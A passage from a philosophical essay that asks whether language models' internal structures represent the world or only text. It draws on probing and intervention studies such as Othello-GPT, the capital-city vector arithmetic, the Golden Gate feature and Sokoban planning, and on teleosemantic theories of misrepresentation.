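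But a probe may compute some of the structure itself instead of reading it from the network. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activation vectors, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the vectors might have stored only the list of moves, and that the probes might have learned enough about Othello to work out the board from it. Later work by Nanda and colleagues makes this less likely, because linear probes, which compute only weighted sums, could also recover the board. Discs change colour repeatedly during a game, so it would be hard to calculate their final colours from a list of moves with a weighted sum.

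Accidental matches become harder to rule out as networks grow. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models offer more opportunities for spurious correlations between activations and other properties. Earlier researchers had found that different models' internal geometries became more alike as the models grew, and took this as a sign that the models were converging on the structure of reality. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for accidental matches, many of these similarities disappeared, though some local ones remained.

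### Changing what the network encodes

To test for Use, Harding proposes reducing the information that a vector carries about a property, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the network does worse at its task. For example, BERT might correctly predict "waves" rather than "wave" for the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us." If it relies on information that "man" is singular, then removing this information should make the two verb forms about equally likely. The intervention must not remove information about how the sentence fits together, or the model might fail because it lacks information about which noun is the subject.

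We don't know how later layers read the vector, so a change that defeats one probe may leave the information available in another form. Harding therefore requires the change to reduce the information available to every successful probe that reads the vector in a way that later layers plausibly might. Baker and colleagues make the related point that information in a brain, even in a convenient format, plays no role in behaviour if it never reaches another part of the system.

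*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that Lasri and colleagues (2022) found that erasing information about grammatical number impaired a language model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. This shows that models can use some of what probes find. But grammatical number is a property of text, so the result doesn't show that models use anything resembling the world beyond text.

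Millière and Buckner describe a further intervention, suggested by Harding's third criterion, Misrepresentation. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe reads the subject's vector as plural. If changing the vector so that the probe reads it as singular also corrects the verb, the vector's error seems to have caused the model's error. But the test presupposes an account of what makes the vector wrong, and doesn't provide one.

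*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion and also objects that Harding's criteria depend too much on the task. The same vectors could represent grammatical number when the model is choosing a verb but not when it is answering a question about geography. If what a state represents changes from task to task, we can't use it to explain the model's behaviour more generally.

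Researchers also edited Othello-GPT's activations so that a probe would read the disc on one square as having changed colour. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so changing one disc's colour can make a move several squares away legal or illegal. After the edit, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, which the network couldn't have memorised from training games.

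The experiment also bears on success relevance. When the internal board no longer matches the real one, the network predicts some moves that are illegal in the real game. So it predicts legal moves because the two boards match, much as Cummins's car reaches the end of the track because its card matches the bends.

However, Othello-GPT may not have a single, coherent model of the board. Millière and Buckner report research suggesting that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined result is usually right. Vafa and colleagues (2024) developed a stricter test, based on a theorem about when two sequences lead to the same state. If two orders of play lead to the same position with the same player to move, a network that tracked the board consistently would treat the same moves as legal in both cases. They applied such tests to games, navigation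 and logic puzzles, and found that networks that did well on the usual tests varied in how coherent their internal models were. A model made up of local rules can still match the board and be useful, so these findings don't invalidate the intervention results, but they limit how much of the network's play we can explain by an internal map of the board.

In larger models, researchers have intervened on single features to see what they do. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses one such feature, a direction in the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was strongly active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in various languages, or showed a picture of it, and only such inputs produced its highest activity. When researchers amplified the feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Asked which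 food at McDonald's had the most calories, it named the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the later layers respond to the feature, but it doesn't show how the feature contributes to good answers, since amplifying it made the answers worse. Removing the feature would be a better test, because it could show whether the model then did worse on questions about the bridge but not on others.

In 2025, researchers traced chains of such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the model combined separately stored facts to answer multi-step questions. When writing poetry, it activated features for possible rhymes before writing the line leading to them. Some features also responded to the same concept in English, French and Chinese. These studies give evidence of causal sensitivity in a commercial model, but the features could have the same effects whether they track things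 in the world or the ways people write about them.

### Vector addition and capital cities

A correspondence of structure requires the network to respond to a relation *between* vectors, not just to single features. Williams's main evidence that language models do this comes from *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). Most language models use a design called the *transformer*, in which each layer adds its results to a running vector x. The feedforward network in each layer calculates a vector o and changes x to x + o.

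Merullo and colleagues gave GPT2-Medium, a model with 24 layers, one country and its capital as an example, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They decoded the running vector after each layer as though that layer were the last. "Poland" was the top prediction up to layer 18, and "Warsaw" replaced it at layer 19. They then saved the vector that the feedforward network had added at layer 19 and inserted it while the model processed a meaningless repeating text containing "China". Nothing in this text suggested capital cities, and the model would normally have continued it with "China", but with the inserted vector the top prediction became "Beijing".

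Suppose, to simplify, that each place has a vector of two numbers. If Poland is (2, 1) and Warsaw is (2, 4), then adding (0, 3) takes us from the country to its capital. If China is (5, 1) and Beijing is (5, 4), the same addition works. A model with this geometry can use one operation to get from many countries to their capitals, because the step is the same for each.

The intervention had mixed results in the real model. Merullo and colleagues tried it on 248 countries and territories, replacing the outputs of several feedforward networks because changing one didn't seem to be enough. On average, the capital rose from about tenth to about third among the possible next words. It ranked first in 21.3 per cent of cases, and in about 37 per cent the intervention had no real effect. That failure rate fell to about 20 per cent for the capitals of US states, and to 4 per cent when the task was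 to capitalise a word's first letter. In a larger model, GPT-J, capitalisation worked well again, but the results for capital cities were weaker.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may never have learned the capitals of countries that texts rarely mention. If so, the intervention should fail mostly for countries whose capitals the unaltered model also gets wrong. If it also fails for many capitals the model knows, the model must have another way of finding them, and a shared step from country to capital would explain only part of the model's success.

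The researchers also tested whether models need these feedforward networks by removing 24 of them from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. On a task about the colours of objects, accuracy fell by 17 per cent when the model could copy the answer from the prompt, and by 73 per cent when it had to capitalise the answer. Feedforward networks therefore seem to matter most when the answer isn't in the prompt. But this doesn't show that the model succeeds because of a particular geometry, since removing the networks also removes whatever else they do.

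Williams acknowledges that his reading of the capitals experiment is partly speculative. He suggests that the model might calculate the step from France to Paris, the example in the prompt, and apply it to Poland. The experiment shows that a fixed vector often has the right effect for different countries, but it doesn't show that the model found the vector by comparing France with Paris.

A much simpler network provides a clearer case. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on *modular addition*, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, but later learned to place numbers around a circle and add their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees, which add up to 420 degrees. That is the same position as 60 degrees,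 or 2 o'clock. The network succeeds because adding angles mirrors adding numbers, although this is a correspondence with arithmetic rather than with anything in the physical world.

### When a mapping proves too much

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies Harding's criteria to a network that researchers can map onto a simple algorithm. One variable in the algorithm records whether two faces show the same expression, and the corresponding part of the network seems to satisfy both Information and Use. But whether a part of the network corresponds to that variable depends on which mappings we allow.

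Suppose a model has memorised the answers to questions such as "Is Rome north of Paris?" A researcher suspects that it stores the cities' latitudes and compares them. Rome is at about 42 degrees and Paris at about 49, so the model answers "no". To test this, she needs to change Rome's latitude inside the model to 60 and see whether the answer becomes "yes". But she first has to decide which change to the vector would count as changing the latitude.

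Suppose a model only looks up memorised answers when asked whether one city is further north than another. A researcher who may use any rule to match latitudes to activation vectors can still make the model appear to compare latitudes. She assigns each pair of latitudes a vector that makes the model answer "yes" if the first latitude is higher and "no" if it isn't. To change Rome's latitude from 42 to 60, she replaces the vector assigned to (42, 49) with the one assigned to (60, 49). The answer changes to "yes", but only because she chose the second vector for that effect. She could use the same method to seem to confirm that the model compares the cities' distances from the North Pole or the lengths of their midsummer days.

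This is the same problem as the neurons and the teapot, and it has a similar solution. The researcher has to decide what counts as changing a latitude before she looks at what the change does. She could use half the cities to find a direction that encodes latitude, then test whether changing the model's internal state along that direction changes its answers to new kinds of question about the other half.

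Limiting the mapping to weighted sums also helps, because an unrestricted mapping may find an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. Harding suggests that a probe standing in for the later layers should be linear and no larger than necessary. She treats these limits as provisional, because the later layers aren't themselves linear and could use information in more complicated ways. A linear probe may therefore miss information that the network uses.

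The experiment on capital cities is fairly resistant to this problem. Merullo and colleagues took the inserted vector from a single ordinary prompt and used it unchanged for other countries. They chose which layers to alter partly by trial and error, but that gave them far less freedom than picking a new vector for every country. The intervention failed in 37 per cent of cases, which is reassuring in one respect because it shows that the test wasn't guaranteed to work.

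### The world or the text about it

Even if a model relies on an internal structure, that structure may match more than one thing outside the model. Bender and Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable and listens to messages between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and begins to answer one of the speakers. The octopus can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the word with one. Bender and Koller think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

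Structural correspondence seems to offer a reply, since the octopus could arrange its internal states for "coconut", "palm" and "beach" to mirror the relations among those things. But Williams points out that the arrangement may mirror the text instead. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that reflect how the colours are related, so a model that copies these patterns will have vectors that resemble colour space, even though it uses only their match with the text. Similarly, a street map can match the layout of the water mains under the streets, even if people use it only to find their way around the streets.

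Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing success relevance directly. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then moved the activation vectors towards or away from values that would make the probes' readings match each city's true location. Williams reports that moving the vectors away made the models much less accurate at completing statements about which country a city was in, while moving them closer made the models slightly more accurate. The improvement matters because almost any large disturbance could make a model worse, but few would make it better.

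These results make it likely that the models use the structure the probes found. But Chen and colleagues tested only the match with geography. Texts mention neighbouring cities together, so moving a city's vector away from its true location may also have disturbed a match with this pattern in the text.

To separate the two readings, Williams proposes adjusting the match with each structure independently. This is possible only where they differ. Texts probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria together with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could change the vectors so that the step that leads from Poland to Warsaw also leads from Australia to Canberra, or she could make it lead to Sydney. She would need to do this for many countries, with changes of similar size, and compare how the model performed across many prompts. If some layer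 exploits the match with real capitals, improving that match should help more than improving the match with the text, and weakening it should do more harm. (What counts as doing better depends on the model's task, which might be to predict text or to answer correctly.)

A model might also rely on both. Williams imagines a prompt that calls for an answer from somebody who knows little geography. The model could first identify the true capital and then use it to find a plausible mistake, so facts about the world would help it predict a false statement. Merullo and colleagues' method of decoding each layer could provide some evidence of this. If the question were about Australia, and "Canberra" ranked first in the middle layers before "Sydney" replaced it, the model would seem to be using the correct answer as a step towards the wrong one. If "Sydney" ranked first throughout, there would be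 no sign of such a step.

Proponents of the rival reading need to specify which statistics of text they mean. If these statistics include every pattern that could help predict what people write, they include whatever can be learned about the world from text, and no experiment could favour one reading over the other. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a case where the two readings are very close. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on symbols produced by *hidden Markov models*, random processes whose hidden states affect which symbols appear. The networks' activation vectors reflected how likely each hidden state was, given the symbols so far.

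To take a simple case, suppose a process is equally likely to be in state X or state Y. It produces the symbol "a" with probability 0.9 in X and 0.2 in Y. After an "a", the probability that it was in X is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

This number is both a statistic calculated from the symbols and an estimate about the process that produced them. Tracking it helps a network predict well, and it would be odd to insist that the network tracks only the symbols. This argument doesn't extend to the vectors for colours or cities, because a model may predict ordinary text quite well from much simpler patterns, such as which words occur together. A useful experiment would compare how well the world and a specific pattern of this kind each account for the vectors.

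### Which findings hold for which systems

Researchers have found world-like structures in several language models, including relations between colours in BERT and related models, and places and dates in Llama-2. The evidence is strongest for places and dates, where the probes worked on new examples and across different prompts. It is weaker for colours, where the match was modest.

There is also good evidence that language models respond to some of what researchers find in them, such as grammatical number, the Golden Gate feature and the spatial directions in DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. It is less clear whether they respond to relations between vectors. GPT2-Medium probably does when it recalls some capital cities, but the results don't support this for all countries or models.

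The best evidence that a match explains success comes from small networks with narrow tasks. The network that adds numbers on a circle relies on a match with arithmetic, and Othello-GPT relies at least partly on a match with the board. The alternative reading is also less useful in these cases, because the rules of the task determine the right answers and there is no wider world behind the training data. Goldstein and Levinstein note that Othello's rules are rather like a grammar that allows some moves and excludes others, so success at Othello is little evidence of whether a model could learn how physical things behave.

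The experiments described here haven't shown that language models trained on ordinary text succeed because their internal structures match the world, rather than because those structures match patterns in the text. Chen and colleagues' results make the first explanation a reasonable hypothesis for geography. Repeating their experiment with a second set of changes, based on how often texts mention the same cities together, would test that hypothesis directly.

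## What a trained network could be wrong about, and whether it can find out

Suppose a language model answers questions about Europe using an internal structure that matches the map. If a border moves and the model's answers stay the same, the model is wrong only if its states have to match Europe itself, not just what people write about Europe. A system that only reads and writes text may seem to have no connection to Europe.

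Bender and Koller make this charge in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with a thought experiment in which an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islanders and learns to impersonate one of them. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply has often followed similar messages. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no way of connecting the word "stick" with sticks. Bender and Koller think its earlier replies made sense only because she assumed a person had sent them.

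Bender and Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker uses it to communicate. A system trained only to predict text gets many examples of e but none of i, so they conclude that it can't learn how the two are related. In 2019 they asked GPT-2, an early language model, for help defending against a bear, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give much better advice. This improvement doesn't directly refute the argument, which covers only systems trained solely to predict text, because developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.

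The argument is about understanding words, but it raises a similar doubt about internal states. Even if the octopus understands no English, it can be wrong about the signals, for example if it expects a short message and a long one arrives. It is harder to see how it could be wrong about coconuts. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) argues that plain language models and chatbots both have *referential* semantics, which connects expressions with things in the world, and that causes inside and outside the system help to ground it. Coconuts do affect the octopus indirectly, since the islanders wouldn't write about them if there were none. But as Williams points out, people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or in the past, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign of a coconut nearby.

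### What training rewards

Williams tries to settle what a model could be wrong about by asking what task it performs. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Until the news spreads, most people still complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it outputs "Warsaw" too. The model is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the next word, because people still usually write "Warsaw".

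Next-word training would even penalise a model that had the news. For each word, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 95 per cent of texts say "Warsaw" and 5 per cent say "Kraków". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of

0.95 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20.

A model that reverses the two probabilities has an average loss of about 2.85, so training would make it less likely to give the true answer.

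Williams chooses between the two tasks by Shea's method of finding out what stabilised the system's behaviour. Next-word training strengthens whatever makes probable words more probable. True answers are often probable, but the training doesn't penalise a probable answer for being false. A model with only this training therefore has the task of predicting text, and it makes no mistake when it outputs "Warsaw". Williams adds that researchers should score such a model by how probable its answers are. Chen and colleagues instead scored two models of this kind by whether they put cities in the right countries.

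In training on human ratings, by contrast, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which they will prefer. Its scores guide further training of the language model. If the raters look for honesty, among other things, they will prefer some answers because they are true. Williams concludes that a model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers, in which case "Warsaw" is a mistake.

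However, raters can only reward what they believe to be true. If they haven't heard about the move either, they will prefer "Warsaw". In training, nearly every true answer was also one that the raters believed, so the history seems to fit both the task of giving true answers and the task of giving answers that raters believe. Knowing how the raters worked would help to decide between the two. If they looked up the answers, the truth helps to explain which ones they rewarded. If they relied on their impressions, how convincing an answer sounded may explain their choices better, and the model's task may have been only to sound convincing.

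Some training avoids raters by using answers that a program can check. If the question is 17 × 24, the program rewards 408 whatever anybody believes. But if Poland moved its capital, a program that checked answers against a list would still reward "Warsaw" until somebody updated the list. The case that checked answers give a network the task of getting things right is therefore strongest in arithmetic and programming, where the checker can do the sum or run the code.

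Even careful raters leave open whether the model's task is to name Poland's capital or *Poland's capital before the move*, because every answer before the move that named one also named the other. A historical theorist can reply that the raters compared each answer with the facts at the time, so answers were rewarded for matching what were then the current facts. A model that still says "Warsaw" after the move no longer matches the current facts, just as a fuel gauge with a jammed needle no longer matches the level in the tank.

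In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They examine a proposal that a system pursues a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. If a mouse in a maze heads for some cheese, its behaviour fits the goals of eating that piece, eating any cheese and relieving its hunger. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so aimless wandering fits that goal as well as any other behaviour would.

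Rajcic and Søgaard criticise measures based on behaviour or internal states. Williams instead relies on history, which can rule out some of these alternatives. The location of Poland's government influenced next-word training only through its effect on text. But history may not distinguish the task of giving true answers from the task of giving true answers that a rater could verify. As with the frog, we may have to accept that some contents are less precise than our descriptions of them.

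### Mistakes about words

Even if next-word training gives a network no task that involves Poland, its states could still be wrong about text. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, gives a detailed account of how. A *word embedding* is a vector that stands for a word inside a network. Mallory's 2023 talk with the same title concerns Word2Vec, an algorithm from 2013 that produces such vectors. In one version of it, each word w has a vector v, each possible neighbour c has a vector u, and the probability that c appears near w is

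P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σₖ exp(u_k · v_w),

where the sum runs over all the words in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to raise the probabilities of words that really do appear near each other.

Mallory applies Millikan's approach, which identifies a state's content by what has to be true for the part of the system that uses the state to do its job. The vector for "Poland" helps predict the words around "Poland" only if it fits the way people use the word. Mallory therefore argues that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. He also classes embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once.

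On this account, the vector for "Poland" becomes wrong when newspapers start to mention Kraków where they used to mention Warsaw, rather than earlier, when the government moves to Kraków. Mallory also argues that changing one embedding into another corresponds to a change in content, much as moving a dot on a map changes which place the dot stands for. Williams reports a well-known example from 2013, in which researchers subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman" and arrived roughly at the vector for "queen". If Mallory is right, this step takes us from the contexts of one word to the contexts of another, rather than from a man to a woman.

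Word2Vec is much simpler than a chatbot. It gets no further training on ratings and has no *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that compare vectors at different positions in a text. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* argues that attention heads matter because they make relations between vectors available to the rest of the computation. It also distinguishes what a network stores in its weights from what its activation vectors carry while processing a particular text. Either could be wrong without the other. A model that stores "Warsaw" as the capital has an outdated fact in its weights. If a model's activations represent "Georgia" as the US state in a question about the Caucasus, they are wrong about this question even if its weights store all the right facts.

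### What researchers can read off a network

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a network's internal states represent. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, argues that their usual methods can't identify a network's errors. Suppose an image network has a vector that represents horses, but a cow at night sometimes activates it. A researcher who looks for whatever correlates with the vector will find horses and some cows. She may conclude that the vector has several unrelated meanings, when it actually means *horse* and the network has mistaken some cows for horses.

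The dialogue's suggested remedy is to find out what training optimised the vector to do. If training strengthened it because it helped with horses, then it can represent horses even though it sometimes responds to cows. One speaker is unsure how far this helps with language models. If a model writes that the earth is flat, we can call that false, but the model may still have predicted the text well, which is what it was trained to do. The other speaker claims only that the appeal to training shows the problem can be solved, not that it is the right solution.

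Among several other proposals in the comments, one reader suggests checking what the network predicts next. If its horse vector leads it to predict that a torch would reveal a horse, the network was wrong. If it gives brown fur and black-and-white patches equal probability, the vector may just mean *horse or cow at night*. This proposal is close to Miłkowski's theory. Researchers could test it by showing a video network the animal in the dark, recording its predictions about the next, brighter frames, and changing the vector to see whether the predictions change too.

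If no cow at night ever appeared in past training, that training arguably can't rule out that the vector means *horse or cow at night*. One could look instead at what future training would correct, much as Buckner's theory does for animals that learn, but a network's future training depends on its developers. If they planned to retrain it on farm animals and then ran out of money, the vector would have meant *horse* until they cancelled the plan. It seems odd that cancelling a plan could change what the vector means.

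Another objection is that the supposed error may come from the researcher's tools. A method for finding vectors might return one that responds to both cats and raccoons, when the network uses a slightly different vector that responds only to cats. Or a later layer might correct the mistake, so that the network as a whole never misclassifies a raccoon as a cat. Training rewards the whole network's output and need not favour accuracy in each part. One reader suggests that a network could recognise objects perfectly with components such as "horse or night cow or submarine", if it had enough of them, suitably arranged.

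This last point limits both Mallory's method and the dialogue's remedy. We can infer a part's content from what training rewarded only if that part made a stable contribution to the rewarded output. Interventions can help establish whether it did.

### Past checks and present checks

During training, something does compare the network's output with a standard. If a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.7 and the text says "Warsaw", the relevant difference is

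0.7 − 1 = −0.3,

and the training program raises the score for "Warsaw" accordingly. Apart from its sign, this looks very like the rat's reward prediction error. But the program that makes the comparison is separate from the network, and developers normally remove it when training ends. If the finished model then says "Warsaw" after the capital has moved, no program compares the answer with anything.

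On historical theories, a chatbot's "Warsaw" can be false even though its training is over, if training can give it functions. Landau and Keren note that language models are not evolved organisms, though they are highly organised and perform complex tasks. But Shea allows functions to come from learning through feedback, and training seems to be learning of this kind.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman* defends a version of teleosemantics that doesn't require an evolutionary past, so even the thoughts of Swampman, a creature formed by chance, can have content. On this version, thoughts are meaningful if we can explain them well as optimised to match the world, just as we explain a grandmaster's moves by a desire to win. A fixed network could pass this test whatever its origins. But if the test is only that this explanation works well for us, Egan can reply that the content belongs to our explanation.

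Miłkowski requires the system itself to be able to detect its errors. A network might meet this requirement during training if we count the training program as part of the system, because the two together can register a mismatch. Their being separate is no objection, since a rat's critic also lies in a different part of its brain from its map. Once developers remove the program, however, the network is like the imagined rat whose map still seemed to be wrong about a new box after researchers had disabled whatever evaluates the map. We should say that the network can still be wrong too, as long as its training gave it a comparable connection with what it represents.

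This comparison favours the historical view, but it doesn't show that trained networks never check for mistakes. A network with fixed weights still computes new activations for each new piece of text, so it could detect a mistake by comparing its earlier activations with the text that follows.

### Surprise inside a language model

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found such a comparison in language models. After each word, a model calculates a probability for every possible next word. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the model is. Five chat models each answered the same 20 prompts, and then each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. A version of one of these models trained only to predict the next word showed no such gap. Among the models tested, the gap was almost absent at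 about 2 billion parameters and clearest at about 70 billion.

Part of the explanation seems to be a signal of surprise. If a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 and "Kraków" 0.05, its surprise is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 when it reads "Warsaw" and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 when it reads "Kraków". G. and Lindsey found an internal state that tracked this quantity and changed how uncertain the model was about later words. They could also read the uncertainty itself from the activations, but changing the activations that encoded it changed the output only marginally. So there is a good case for calling the surprise signal control information, but not the uncertainty.

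The signal compares the model's prediction with what arrived, as Miłkowski's theory requires, but the prediction is about text. Suppose a user writes that the capital of Poland is Kraków. The surprise shows that an unlikely word has appeared, not that "Warsaw" is false, and the signal would be just as large if the user were joking. It doesn't even show that the prediction about text was inaccurate, because a word with a probability of 0.05 should appear about once in every 20 such cases. The model becomes less confident after a surprise, which is a sensible response to unreliable predictions but doesn't correct any of them.

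### Words that the model didn't choose

Chatbots can sometimes detect a different kind of mismatch, between what they were about to write and what appears in their replies. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) wrote the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, a technique known as *prefilling*. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test after inserting a vector for "bread" into the model's activations before the point where the word appeared, the model accepted the word as one it had meant to write.

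If the model had judged only by whether "bread" suited the conversation, the inserted vector should have made no difference. The result suggests that the model used its earlier activations, which normally carry some trace of what it was going to write. An earlier state with the directive content *write such-and-such* had gone unfulfilled, and the model could detect this. Lindsey could make this check fail, but that doesn't count against it, because people's memories of what they meant to say are fallible too.

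In another experiment, Lindsey told models that researchers might insert a "thought" into their activations and asked them to report whether one was present. Under the best conditions, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the inserted concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable and says the mechanisms behind them could be shallow. The setting was artificial, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may perform differently.

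It is also unclear how far the check on prefilled words guides behaviour. G. and Lindsey found that models can report when somebody has prefilled their replies, but that this ability relies on a different mechanism from the surprise signal and operates only just before the model gives its verdict. A check that runs only when somebody asks for it is a weak form of evaluated control. Like the surprise signal, it concerns the text of a conversation, so neither could show a model that Poland had moved its capital.

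### Plans in a puzzle game

Sokoban provides a clearer target. It is a puzzle where the player pushes boxes around walls and onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned to play by trial and error on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. Its designers didn't give it an explicit model of the game that it could use to try out moves in advance.

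The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which Bush and colleagues take to be the agent's plan.

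To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a longer one. The agent normally took the short route. They then altered its activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the longer route read as the direction the agent would need to take. When the routes were for the agent itself, it solved the level by the longer route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random changes of similar size. When the routes were for a box, it did so in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes.

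These plans are good examples of control information about a target. A plan to push a box along a corridor works only if the corridor is open, so a wall across it makes the plan wrong in Bickhard's sense, because one of its presuppositions is false. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples where it seems to form a short route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one, but they don't count how often this happens. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans the probes read became more accurate as it waited. But accuracy here meant agreement with what the agent later did, so the plans could have scored higher just by becoming settled.

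A better test would wait until the agent had formed a plan, then add a wall across the planned route in some trials and an equally visible wall somewhere harmless in others. If the agent changed its plan mainly when the route was blocked, and did so before reaching the wall, it would be checking whether the plan still fitted the board. Bush and colleagues show examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, so the experiment looks feasible.

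Many agents of this kind learn with a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward, like the one van der Meer and Redish attribute to the rat. The training program usually compares the critic's estimates with the rewards that follow and adjusts the weights. After training, that comparison need not continue, and the agent may act without using the critic. Having learned with a critic is therefore not enough, because the critic's estimates would have to keep affecting the agent's choices, and something in the agent would have to respond when those estimates turned out wrong.

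### Reasoning and tools

Some language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which sometimes corrects itself in its reasoning. Suppose such a model works out 17 × 24 and gets 398. It then checks the result by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, gets 408, and changes its answer. It has compared two results for the same product, and they could have agreed.

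A model might write "wait, that's wrong" because training rewarded texts containing such phrases, whether or not there was a mistake. To test this, researchers could plant errors in some steps and leave others alone. A model that checks its work should revise the wrong steps much more often than the right ones. But this kind of checking can't expose a false belief that both the original answer and the check depend on. If a model has "Kraków" stored as Poland's capital, a second attempt will probably produce "Kraków" again.

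A tool can provide information that the weights lack. Suppose an agent has to book a hotel near Poland's parliament. It starts searching in Warsaw, then opens the parliament's website and finds an address in Kraków. If it switches its search to Kraków, it has corrected an expectation about Poland by consulting a source that depends on where the parliament is now. The website is text, but people also learn about most capitals by reading. Williams mentions systems that do more than read, such as SayCan, a robot guided by a language model. It can respond to a spilled drink by finding a sponge and going to the spill.

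An agent could also change course without treating the result as evidence. Suppose it also switches to Kraków when the website is down and it gets an error message. Its behaviour would then depend on whether the tool worked rather than on what the tool revealed. An agent would have a much better claim to be checking a fact about Poland if it gave up "Warsaw" when the site contradicted it, but kept "Warsaw" and looked for another source when the site was down.

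The table applies Miłkowski's conditions to five kinds of system. The conditions are that the system has internal states that affect what it is ready to do, that it ascribes characteristics to a target, and that there is an evaluation of what it has ascribed.

| System | Do its states change what it is ready to do? | What could its target be? | Does it evaluate its states in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
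| Fixed text predictor | Yes, by changing which words are likely | The text that comes next | At most slightly, through surprise at new words |
| Chat model | Yes | Text, and perhaps the facts it is asked about | Sometimes its own wording, but not outside facts |
| Reasoning model that checks its work | Yes | The problem it is solving | Yes, if a second method can contradict the first |
| Tool-using agent | Yes | Files, websites, objects and the facts they bear on | Yes, if it treats results as evidence about the target |
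| Agent with a critic | Yes | Future reward, or the layout of a game if it plans | Only if the critic still affects its choices and can itself be corrected |

All five meet the control condition, which is very easy to satisfy. They differ in the last column, which depends more on how people use a network than on the network itself. The same weights can run a chat model on Monday and a tool-using agent on Tuesday. On Miłkowski's theory, the state that leads the model to write "Warsaw" could be wrong about Poland on Tuesday but not on Monday, even if the activations were identical. Similarly, a thermostat's metal strip does a different job in a different machine. But if the internet connection fails for an hour on Tuesday, we have to decide whether the state loses its content until the connection returns, which is Hundertmark's blindfold problem again. On a historical theory, the state has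 the same content on both days.

Buckner's theory gives a third result because it requires errors to lead to learning that makes them less likely. The agent that found the address in Kraków will use it for the rest of that task, but its weights still hold "Warsaw". Unless something saves the correction, it will make the same mistake the next day. Its activations during the task may have forward-looking content, but the fact stored in its weights doesn't, unless we count the developers who might retrain the agent as part of how it learns.

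### Whether it matters that networks have no needs

Trained networks have no biological needs such as hunger. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* describes large language models as the first highly sophisticated systems to arise without anything like the perceptual, developmental or evolutionary processes thought to produce representation in animals. Miłkowski also appeals to biology, explaining that a rat's errors matter to it because reward is biologically significant.

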